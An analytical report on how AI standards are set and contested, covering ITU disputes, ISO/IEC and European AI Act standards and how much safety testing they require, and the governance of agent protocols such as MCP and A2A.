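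In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. That month Arielle Roth, who heads the American telecommunications agency NTIA, opposed making the ITU an internet regulator but backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election, according to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026).

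American officials are more willing to work on AI standards outside the UN. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the measurement agency NIST. It told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI has since taken up standards for AI agents. NIST also began writing "zero drafts", including one on testing and evaluating AI. It develops these early texts with outside experts and then offers them to standards bodies. Supplying the first text gives the government an advantage without requiring any extra votes.

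The EU relies more on law. In its 2022 standards strategy, the European Commission proposed the EEA-only rule for final decisions on requested standards to limit influence from outside Europe. At the ITU, European governments coordinate their positions and submit them jointly, as they did in both disputes.

The United Kingdom signed the European paper on New IP in December 2020. In April 2021, after the Brexit transition had ended, it sent its own paper against the face recognition project. Since 2022 the British government has supported the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory to help people take part in standards work. The Hub mostly increases attendance and leaves participants to decide what to argue for.

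### Counting proposals, posts and signatures

The papers for SG16's April 2021 meeting allow a small test of how far the volume of contributions leads to adoption. ITU lists 105 contributions, and 31 of the last 50 had at least one Chinese sponsor. Those 50 included seven drafts that Chinese organisations submitted for consent, the step that opens the alternative process. The group approved six of them for that step. It also approved two of three South Korean drafts for consent and moved the third to the traditional process.

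Chinese organisations also proposed nine new projects in those papers, and the meeting summary lists at least six of them among the projects the group agreed to start. A Russian proposal succeeded too. These numbers are small and come from one study group, but SG16 seems to have accepted most proposals regardless of who submitted them. If so, China supplied many of the adopted texts mainly because it submitted many proposals.

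Few countries attend the meetings where they could object. ITU (2026) counted 509 participants from 35 countries at the July 2026 meeting of SG21, which now covers multimedia, so about four-fifths of the ITU's 194 member states had nobody there. The facial recognition project failed even though SG16's chair during the dispute was Noah Luo of Huawei, who also chaired the July 2026 meeting, according to ITU.

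The United States holds the secretariat of SC 42 and nominated its chair, while China holds one of the five convenor posts in the committee's own working groups. Outsiders cannot test whether countries vote together because there is no public record of votes.

At the ITU, signatures on joint papers are the closest substitute for voting records. By that measure, the largest bloc in both disputes was European. In the New IP dispute, the 22 European signatories outnumbered the African supporters by more than two to one, although a single objector would have been enough to prevent consensus.

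One country can also dominate a standards body without sending a delegation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, admits organisations as members and has no national votes. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) finds that half of the representatives in W3C's chartered groups come from 20 of the 397 participating organisations, and that the United States has by far the largest presence. Apart from invited experts, the four largest contingents belong to browser makers. These counts measure presence, and are weaker evidence of who edits the texts or chairs the groups.

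### Is the influence large?

People who think state-backed delegations change what is adopted can point to the standards that passed while attention was on face recognition. Surveillance companies obtained common protocols, requirements and tests for much of the equipment used with cameras. Few governments objected, probably because such standards look routine. A company that helped write a standard may already have a product that meets it, as ZTE apparently did with street lights.

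ITU standards may also matter more in countries that lack the means to write their own. Richard Wingfield, then head of legal at the rights organisation Global Partners Digital, told the Financial Times that African states "tend to go along" with China and the ITU for this reason. Experts the newspaper consulted said that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Some of these countries also buy Chinese infrastructure. An ITU Recommendation could therefore shape procurement in dozens of countries even though it is not binding.

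A state that subsidises standards work also has the advantage of persistence, because it can keep sending delegates and revised proposals for years while its opponents have to notice each proposal. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, called on governments to be vigilant at the ITU and to have the right people paying attention.

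The sceptics have a strong argument. China's two most prominent proposals both failed, even though one had a ministry's signature and the other went through a study group with a Huawei chairman. The successful texts may only reflect the tendency of large camera manufacturers to write many camera standards. American browser makers are similarly prominent at W3C, and few people would call them a state delegation.

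Critics may also overestimate what a standard can do. The Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020) dismissed the alarm over New IP, pointing out that governments already censor platforms, shut down networks and carry out mass surveillance under existing standards. It called the reported idea of a central point that could cut off an internet address "laughably infeasible", because the world's governments and businesses would have to agree on who controlled it. If the paper is right, blocking New IP prevented little harm.

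Both sides may be right about different texts. The record supports the sceptics on proposals that would change who controls the internet or what facial data police may store, because these attract opponents and the ITU's rules let a few opponents block them. It supports the other side on ordinary protocols. A strict AI safety requirement is likely to attract the same opposition as face recognition did, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the ITU for this purpose.

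### Up, down or sideways?

China's domestic rules make test requirements demanding enough to include a pass mark, but on subjects that other countries would not accept. If China submitted the same refusal rates to SC 42, many countries would probably object to the list of forbidden subjects before discussing the percentages. The EU also makes requirements more demanding, by asking for standards specific enough to support a law. American policy has opposing effects, since NIST offers standards bodies a draft on testing while the White House tries to keep AI governance out of the UN.

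The facial recognition dispute shows how governments can block a harmful text without producing a safer one. The Europeans asked SG16 to delete the project rather than add limits on error rates or a ban on recording race. Deletion made sense if they thought the ITU was the wrong place for the subject. It was also much easier, because it took only one paper and one objection, while safeguards would have needed experts to draft them and everyone else to accept them. The ITU still had surveillance protocols but no face recognition standard that could have restrained their use.

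Some of the texts that passed contain tests. In 2020 SG16 completed metrics for benchmarking the processors that run neural networks, and the 2021 specification for surveillance networks also concerns testing. These texts can reach level 3 on the four-level scale, but their tests are of equipment, so a camera that passes a network test may still identify the wrong person. Delegations that promote their companies' products have good reason to support such tests.

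Governments have people who are better qualified for safety testing than the delegates they usually send. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), SC 42's members mostly lack the institutes' depth of technical expertise in AI, but the institutes had largely stayed out of the committee's work. If institute evaluators wrote the prompts and scoring method for the refusals standard, other countries could criticise and improve a working test instead of having to invent one during a comment meeting, though the country that sent the evaluators would still have only one vote.

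## How much safety testing do the adopted standards require?

Companies that follow ISO, IEC and European standards on AI may have to do a lot of testing, but they choose most of the tests and pass marks themselves. The table covers 13 documents on subjects close to safety, of which eight have been adopted and five are still in development. None of the 13 appears to set a performance limit, the highest of the four levels.

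The last column gives the highest level a company has to meet to claim conformity. A testing requirement counts as level 3 only if the document specifies the method. If the company writes its own test plan, it counts as a process requirement (level 2).

| Document | Status | Approval rule | Content | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard, 2023 | SC 42's double test | Run a management system for AI; "Documented information shall be available as evidence" of faults and corrections | 2 |
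| ISO/IEC 23894 | International Standard, 2023 | Double test | "Guidance" on managing AI risk | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | International Standard, 2025 | Double test | Guidance on assessing a system's impact on people and society | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | International Standard, 2025 | Double test | Requirements for bodies that audit companies against 42001 | 2, for auditors |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International Standard, 2023 | Double test | Mathematical methods for checking the robustness of neural networks | 3, with the limit left open |
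| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Enquiry draft, December 2025 | Double test | Statistical robustness tests; "A threshold shall be determined ahead of the assessment" | 3, with the limit left open |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical Specification, 2025 | Two-thirds of P-members voting | "Requirements and guidance" on testing AI systems | 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Project registered in April 2025 | Two-thirds of P-members voting | "Technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming | None planned |
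| EN 18286 | European standard, 2026 | CEN's weighted vote | Test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" | 2 |
| prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | CEN's weighted vote | Risk management; "does not specify acceptable risk levels" | 2 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Committee draft | CEN's weighted vote | "High-level horizontal requirements" on robustness | Probably 2 |
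| prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | CEN's weighted vote | Cybersecurity measures, attack tests and acceptance criteria | 2 or 3 |
| ITU-T F.748.44 | ITU Recommendation | Probably the alternative process | Benchmarks for foundation models | Probably 3 |

The wording for EN 18286 is from the October 2025 enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the published text may differ. The ratings for ISO/IEC 24029-2, the ITU Recommendation, prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18282 are tentative because they are based on titles, scopes or lists of contents.

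### Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and its requirements concern the organisation's management rather than its products. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To conform, it has to:

1. decide which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers
2. adopt an AI policy, set objectives and give people clear responsibilities
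3. assess risks against criteria it sets itself, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society
4. choose measures to deal with the risks, check them against the 38 controls in Annex A, and give a reason for including or leaving out each control
5. carry out the measures, train staff and keep records
6. audit the management system, review the results with senior managers and correct any faults

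One of the controls covers verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The company has to document which checks it will use and the criteria for using them. For example, it might compare the rankings of equally qualified men and women and accept an average gap of up to ten places. An auditor could question such a generous limit, but the standard sets no figure to compare it with.

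ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the certification bodies that carry out these audits. These bodies certify the management system, not the software, so a certificate does not show that the rankings are fair.

### Conforming to EN 18286

EN 18286 covers some of the same ground, but for the narrower purpose of supporting Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. In its enquiry draft, "quality" means meeting the Act's requirements, while in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, the term also includes what customers expect.

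The hiring software company must first identify the legal requirements for each system and write a strategy for complying with them. The strategy covers the Act's essential requirements, which include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For each requirement, the company can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a common specification, another standard, or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

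The company then turns the legal requirements into specifications that an engineer can verify. A maximum gap between groups of applicants might be specific enough, but "treats applicants fairly" would not be.

The testing clause is the strictest part of the draft. The company must write test plans that suit the system's purpose and any misuse the company can reasonably foresee. Others must be able to reproduce the tests, and the plans must state in advance what result is acceptable. The company must finish validation before selling the software, and it decides how often to repeat the process.

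After selling the software, a company must still monitor it in use, check suppliers and review changes. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 days if someone dies and two days if critical infrastructure is involved. These deadlines are almost the only fixed numbers in the draft, and they come from the AI Act.

Some of the draft's other provisions are weaker. A company "should consider" consulting people whose rights the system could affect. The same clause includes an example in which consulting workers about software for recruiting or managing them is "essential", but an example cannot create a requirement. The draft also says a company "can" set up a process for reporting concerns. This process is an Annex A control in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company must adopt it or justify leaving it out. The European draft is weaker here, possibly because Article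 17 does not require such a process.

### What neither standard requires a company to prove

Neither standard requires a company to prove that its model reaches a given accuracy, refuses harmful requests, withstands a particular attack or lacks dangerous capabilities. A company could meet the testing clause in EN 18286 with a strict limit or a lax one, as long as it documents the limit and tests against it.

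EN 18286 still comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to requiring a safe product. A company that follows it needs a strategy for meeting the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, and a lax limit may fail those requirements. But EN 18286 does not set the level of accuracy required, which has to come from another harmonised standard, a regulator or the company.

### Standards that describe tests

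SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks contains the most specific methods. A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to check how a network behaves across a defined range of inputs. Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as an enquiry draft in December, covers statistical tests.

One method in Part 3 measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions. Suppose a speech recognition system gets 94% of words right in clean recordings and 87% in noisy ones, a drop of seven points. If the company chose a threshold of ten points, the company "shall" consider the system robust. If it chose five, the system fails. The company has to set the threshold before the assessment and record its reasons, so it can't pick a pass mark after seeing the score. But the draft gives no number, only guidance that the threshold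 should reflect the task, the context and good practice.

A system can also pass a robustness test in Part 3 without being safe. The test checks whether the system's output stays the same when the input contains typing errors, so a chatbot that gives the same dangerous instructions with and without the errors would pass.

The 42119 series applies existing software testing standards to AI. Members voted on Part 2 between 9 June and 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 2 covers tests of data quality and models, among others. ISO/IEC's abstract describes a risk-based approach, in which a system's risks determine which tests are suitable. The same document can therefore apply to a medical device and a film recommender, but the company chooses the tests.

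Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. ISO/IEC define its scope as guidance on planning and running these exercises, so no company would have to do one to conform. Part 8 would come closest to the refusals standard. ISO/IEC's proposal covers the assessment of systems that generate text, counts safety as part of quality and includes requirements as well as guidance.

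ITU-T F.748.44 covers benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, so the Recommendation probably reaches level 3. However, the scores may measure ability more than safety, and a company does not have to report them unless a regulator or buyer requires it.

### Where ISO/IEC standards fall short of the AI Act

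The AI Act uses harmonised standards and the CE mark, long-established tools of European product safety law (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). ISO/IEC work on AI management focuses on organisations rather than products, which accounts for many of the gaps that European analysts have found.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, first studied a plan that JTC 21 proposed in January 2023. It concluded that the existing international standards partly met the Act's requirements, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). After the EU adopted the Act, the Joint Research Centre, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, set out the problems in more detail:

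- International standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.
- Many modern systems, including generative AI, fall outside existing international standards.

Risk management can protect a company without protecting the people its software affects. For example, if hiring software rejects good applicants, the company risks losing customers, and each applicant risks losing a job. The company could manage its own risk well by improving its marketing, without helping any applicant.

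Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, viewed ISO/IEC 23894 more favorably. The paper found that the standard aligned with the Act's rules on human oversight and documentation, although its voluntary nature was a weakness in places with less regulation. But Sankaran compared the documents by broad subject, and two texts can both cover risk management while protecting different people. The Joint Research Centre's analysis is therefore the better guide to whether a company that follows the standard would comply with the Act.

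ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected for Article 17, has gaps. In webinar slides, BSI (2026) compared the article with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001 and found that neither standard provides for a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which ISO/IEC 42001 controls to use.

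### What the European drafts changed

In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, JTC 21 copied the ISO/IEC 42001 clause on documenting faults word for word and adapted the clauses on senior managers, policy and objectives to the purpose of the law. It dropped the list of optional controls.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, differs more from the ISO approach. According to the scope in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it is not for managing risks to organisations. Companies have to identify hazards to people, estimate the risks, reduce them and check that the measures work. A separate clause covers testing, including tests in real-world conditions. Companies must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify what level is acceptable.

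Under JTC 21's logging draft, an AI system "shall" have the technical capability to record events automatically, according to iTeh Standards. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the company has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. These requirements would help investigators, but a system could meet them and still make bad decisions.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has the longest list of tests. Its clause on verification covers poisoned training data, inputs that trick a model, attempts to extract confidential information, and red teaming. The draft defines prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a chatbot's input, but its clause on threats to generative AI is no more than about a page long, according to the list of contents from iTeh Standards. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the introduction allows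 a provider to use other measures that it can justify.

Work on accuracy has moved more slowly than work on risk and cybersecurity. In 2025 JTC 21 planned a single document on accuracy and robustness, and the Serbian standards institute's page *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) shows that draft at the committee stage until May 2026. Accuracy now has its own part, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as applying to all sectors. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the date work on that part began, three months after the risk and cybersecurity drafts went to enquiry.

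The Joint Research Centre accepted in its brief that standards may be unable to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted them instead to make companies show that the thresholds they choose are suitable. The Commission's request excludes the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, although the standards should cover high-risk systems that contain one. The most advanced models are therefore mostly outside the standards work, and other organisations evaluate them.

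### Documents that passed the same vote

If the voting rule determined how much a standard required, documents that passed the same vote should be about equally strict. They are not:

| Approval rule | Contains requirements | Contains only guidance |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42's double test | ISO/IEC 42001, 42006 and 24029-2 | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 |
| Two-thirds of SC 42's P-members voting | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (planned) |
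| CEN's weighted vote | EN 18286 | EN ISO/IEC 23894 |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements and ISO/IEC 23894 gives only advice, although both came from the same committee in the same year and passed the same two-part voting test. Their purposes explain this difference better than the votes do. Companies wanted a certificate for AI management, and an auditor needs requirements to check a company against. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk, which also contain only advice. The same explanation fits ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditors.

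Technical Specifications provide some evidence that SC 42's quarter rule is not what keeps tests out of its standards. The rule does not apply to Technical Specifications, so stricter texts should pass more easily in that form. Yet Part 2 of the testing series goes no further than ISO/IEC 42001, and the red-teaming part will contain no requirements.

Risk management offers the closest comparison in Europe. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard in February 2024, and it remained guidance (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894*, 2024). JTC 21's own draft, prEN 18228, contains requirements. Both fall under CEN's voting rules, but only prEN 18228 responds to a request from the Commission. The comparison is weakened because the draft has not yet passed a formal vote, and because members adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a finished text instead of writing it.

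These comparisons do not rule out that the vote influenced drafting. Drafters may have limited a project to guidance because they expected requirements to be voted down.

### Scope, measurement and the law

Legal demand best explains why some documents contain requirements and others only advice. For example, SC 42 plans to give guidance on red teaming, while JTC 21 lists it under the testing requirements of a draft that supports the AI Act. Immature methods cannot explain this contrast, because both committees address the same technique. Even with this legal demand, the European drafts do not reach level 4, because they let the company set the limits.

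The aim of covering every sector better explains the missing limits. SC 42 writes standards for all industries, and the AI Act's high-risk category is also broad. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable in software that sorts job applications for a person to read, but unacceptable in software that helps control a power grid. The pass marks that standards bodies have set or planned apply to narrower types of product, as with China's limits for chatbots and IEEE's project on inspecting household appliances.

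Immature measurement is also a factor. Part 3 of the robustness series includes two methods that companies should use only to compare networks, because the scores do not show whether a single network is robust enough. In prEN 18282, JTC 21 notes that security techniques are more mature for some types of AI system than for others. If a committee used such methods to set a fixed limit, safe systems could fail and dangerous ones could pass.

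This evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Eight of the 13 come from SC 42 and four from JTC 21, so they are not independent cases. The selection also favours subjects close to safety and leaves out most of what SC 42 has published. Only one of the eight adopted texts is a standard JTC 21 wrote itself, and only one comes from the ITU, the body where one or two governments can block a draft. A single Recommendation cannot show how that power affects safety requirements, especially if it passed because no government objected.

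## Why are agent protocols agreed faster than safety tests?

Companies and governments also write technical rules outside the formal standards bodies, and they have moved fastest on AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking a flight or editing a company's files. To use another company's software, an agent needs a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and by July 2026 its main software kits had close to 500 million downloads a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Automated installations inflate this figure, but no shared safety test for advanced AI has spread nearly as far.

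### Two bargaining problems

Suppose companies A and B both sell chatbots and agents. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth, in millions of dollars, compared with no agreement.

| Outcome | Company A | Company B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A's protocol | +10 | +7 | +5 |
| Both use B's protocol | +7 | +10 | +5 |
| Both adopt a strict safety test | +2 | −6 | +20 |
| Both adopt an easy safety test | −1 | −1 | 0 |

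Both companies gain from either protocol, because each one's agents can then work with the other's tools. They may argue over whose version to use, but the company that loses the argument still gains $7 million.

The strict test costs each company $1 million to run. A passes and gains $3 million in sales, while B fails and loses $5 million. The test is worth $16 million overall because it prevents fraud, but B rejects it. A's gain is too small to compensate B, and the people the test would protect have no practical way to pay. If neither company knows which will fail, each expects to lose $2 million on average, so both reject the test. The easy test has no support either, since everyone passes and nobody gains.

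Buyers could change this. If hospitals bought only tested chatbots, and that policy brought each company another $7 million, B would end up $1 million ahead and accept the strict test. A law that kept untested chatbots off the market could have the same effect.

Engineers can also check a protocol much more easily than a safety test, a difference the table leaves out. They can see whether two programs exchange messages correctly, whereas a safety test has to predict harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that changing the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. That was the position in early 2025, and a year later NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning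 to emerge".

### Who decides on MCP and A2A

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation to take over MCP and two other projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The new foundation's eight top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). Each has a seat on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026 (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

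Two Lead Maintainers and six Core Maintainers decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), meeting every two weeks to vote on proposals under the project's governance rules. Anyone can submit a proposal through a process introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, but a Lead Maintainer can veto any decision, and both Lead Maintainers work at Anthropic. The second, Den Delimarsky, took the post in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Lead Maintainers can also appoint Core Maintainers directly, according to the project's contributor rules.

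One person can block a change to MCP, whereas blocking a text on the ITU's faster route takes two governments. MCP still had a major revision in July 2026, eight months after the previous one. Its veto holders want the protocol to spread, so the veto causes little delay. Voting rules alone are therefore a poor guide to a body's speed.

The foundation's first joint product fits the protocol rows of the table. OpenAI had a software kit for showing forms and charts inside a chatbot, and independent developers had built a rival method for MCP. OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two into a single extension, MCP Apps, and launched it seven weeks after the foundation began. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, credits neutral governance. Commercial interest may have mattered as much, since developers could now write one app for both companies' chatbots.

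Agent2Agent (A2A) developed in a similar way. It lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, with a steering committee of eight companies. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that summer.

These protocols contain security rules but little about how an agent should behave. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, software must check which server issued a login code before using it, and may not use one server's credentials with another. These rules make it harder to steal access, but they do not stop an agent with valid access from deleting the wrong files. A tool can pause and ask the user to confirm an action, but the 2025 versions only recommended that a person be able to refuse. Most of MCP is therefore level 1 content (terms and interfaces), with binding rules on access.

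Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) lists five similar priorities for future work, including a standard way to recognise agents that act for a user who isn't present. The Agentic AI Foundation has also started a certificate, but it covers people's knowledge of MCP, not the safety of products (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*).

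### A protocol that took longer

A protocol that was agreed slowly helps to separate the two explanations, conflicting interests and difficult measurement. The IETF has no formal membership and no binding votes. The chair of a working group judges rough consensus more by the objections than by the number of supporters. The chair can move on once the group has considered and answered an objection, even if the objector is still unhappy, but a serious technical flaw is supposed to hold up a draft even if most participants want to proceed. A company therefore gains less from sending 20 employees than it would in a body that counts votes.

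In early 2025 the IETF started a working group called AI Preferences to define a signal websites can use to state whether AI developers may train on their content. This is level 1 work, and websites have used a similar file to guide search engines since 1994. The group planned to finish its drafts by August 2025 but missed the date.

Writing this signal doesn't require measuring harm, so the participants' interests can explain the delay but immature testing can't. A broad definition of "training" protects publishers and limits the data AI developers can use, so one side loses by it, as with the strict safety test. This is only one working group, and the difficulty of defining AI uses may also have slowed it. Still, the case suggests that agreement depends more on who stands to lose than on whether a text specifies an interface or a test.

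The IETF's slower work also helps faster groups. MCP's new rule on login codes comes from a finished IETF standard, and the August roadmap includes plans for wider use of another. MCP's maintainers could move quickly partly because the IETF had already debated the security design.

### The American government's agent standards

The US government has also put agent standards ahead of common tests. In February 2026 NIST's AI centre, CAISI, started a programme to support industry-led standards, support open protocols, and research agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST identifies gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform companies' work, but leaves the companies to write the standards.

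*We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order also makes it more likely that the American proposal in Doha used "super intelligence" just as a new name for AI.

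The work on identity was still under way in October, when Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published the second article in a NIST series on the subject. NIST has also been writing guidance on testing:

- Draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, was open for comment until March 2026.
- Draft AI 200-2 came out in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that evaluation methods vary widely between fields.
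- A draft on "uplift" followed in November, with comments due by February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it.

These drafts do not create a common safety test that companies must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes how organisations build their own evaluations in four stages under AI 200-2. NIST does not need national bodies to approve its guidance, yet it also leaves the choice of test to the user. The variety of AI uses explains this better than voting rules do.

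### Who writes the rules for testing advanced models

Since the European standards request leaves out general-purpose models, developers of the most capable ones follow rules from elsewhere.

| Source | Who decides | What it involves | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts wrote it and the Commission endorsed it | Risk assessments, model evaluations and reports to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but helps signatories show that they meet legal duties |
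| Company frameworks | Each company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with extra safeguards above a threshold | The company's own promise |
| Government institutes | Officials, by agreement with developers | Tests of selected models, and published methods | Voluntary in most cases |
| MLCommons | Its member organisations | A shared set of prompts and a grading scale | Voluntary |

Experts consulted about 1,000 participants while writing the Code of Practice and published the final text in July 2025, without a ballot. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs must evaluate its models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also state in advance which levels of risk it will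 accept and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators.

The Code is more demanding than most ISO texts on AI, but it is still mainly a process requirement, because companies choose many of the tests and set their own limits. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, although the AI Act's duties still apply to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, both companies, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, report testing for some dangerous capabilities. A company can adopt a strict limit quickly because nobody else has to approve it, but it can relax the limit just as quickly. It could also write a test that its own model passes.

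Government institutes have a smaller commercial stake in the results. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Because it also has to promote American dominance of international standards, other countries may not see it as neutral. Several of its published assessments are of Chinese models.

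The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST reports that the network has published key practices and open questions on evaluation. The network cannot require companies to follow the practices. An institute's priorities may also change with its government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the White House was planning in October 2026 to move three senior CAISSI officials onto its own staff.

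The institutes face the hardest measurement problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggested a randomised trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. This comes closer to measuring the harm, but takes far longer than running 1,000 prompts.

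The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium and SC 42 liaison, comes closest to the invented refusals standard. Released in December 2024, it uses 24,000 prompts across 12 types of hazard and gives chatbots one of five grades. MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. The benchmark is a shared method, level 3 on the scale, but developers don't have to take the test, and it covers everyday misuse more than the most dangerous capabilities.

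National bodies have no vote in any of these four groups, and none of the groups has set a common pass mark for dangerous capabilities. If voting in ISO were the main obstacle, at least one group outside ISO should have set such a mark by now.

### Choosing the forum

A proposer who expects to lose in one standards body can turn to forum shopping, which means choosing a body whose rules or members suit the proposal. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses a related term, "regulatory venue shopping", for companies that exploit differences between countries' rules. It also cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, so proposers have many bodies to choose from.

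A developer whose chatbot already passes the refusals test could start an IEEE entity project, which needs only three organisations, or take the test to MLCommons. A rival that expects to fail could argue that the subject belongs in SC 42 because it affects every country. That argument would be reasonable, and if it succeeded, the test would go to a body where a quarter of the votes can stop it. A ministry that wants the test to have legal effect would prefer CEN.

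The dispute over New IP centered on the same kind of choice, between the ITU and the IETF. Both sides could defend their choice on technical grounds, so an observer can't easily tell forum shopping from a sincere view about which body has the expertise.

Forum shopping can help safety as well as harm it. If a few countries block a good test in SC 42, its supporters can publish it elsewhere and show that it works. But companies can also avoid a demanding body, and those that take a voluntary test will mostly be those that expect to pass.

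### Will formal standards follow?

MCP probably doesn't need ISO approval, because developers already use it and its maintainers revise it faster than a committee could approve a fixed text. A project that took ISO's full 36 months could produce a standard several revisions out of date. ISO approval could become worthwhile if governments began to ask for formally approved agent protocols in their contracts, as they did with document formats before the OOXML ballots. The foundation could then submit MCP through SC 42's adoption process and skip most of the committee's drafting.

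The case for formal standards is stronger for evaluation rules because regulators, buyers and auditors need a text to refer to. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The code could remain in use for years because the European Commission has not requested a standard to replace it. The Commission explains that signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

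Procurement offers a shorter route, since a safety test could gain force through it without any vote in a standards body. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to comment early on CAISI's agent work because practical standards may later influence procurement and supervision.

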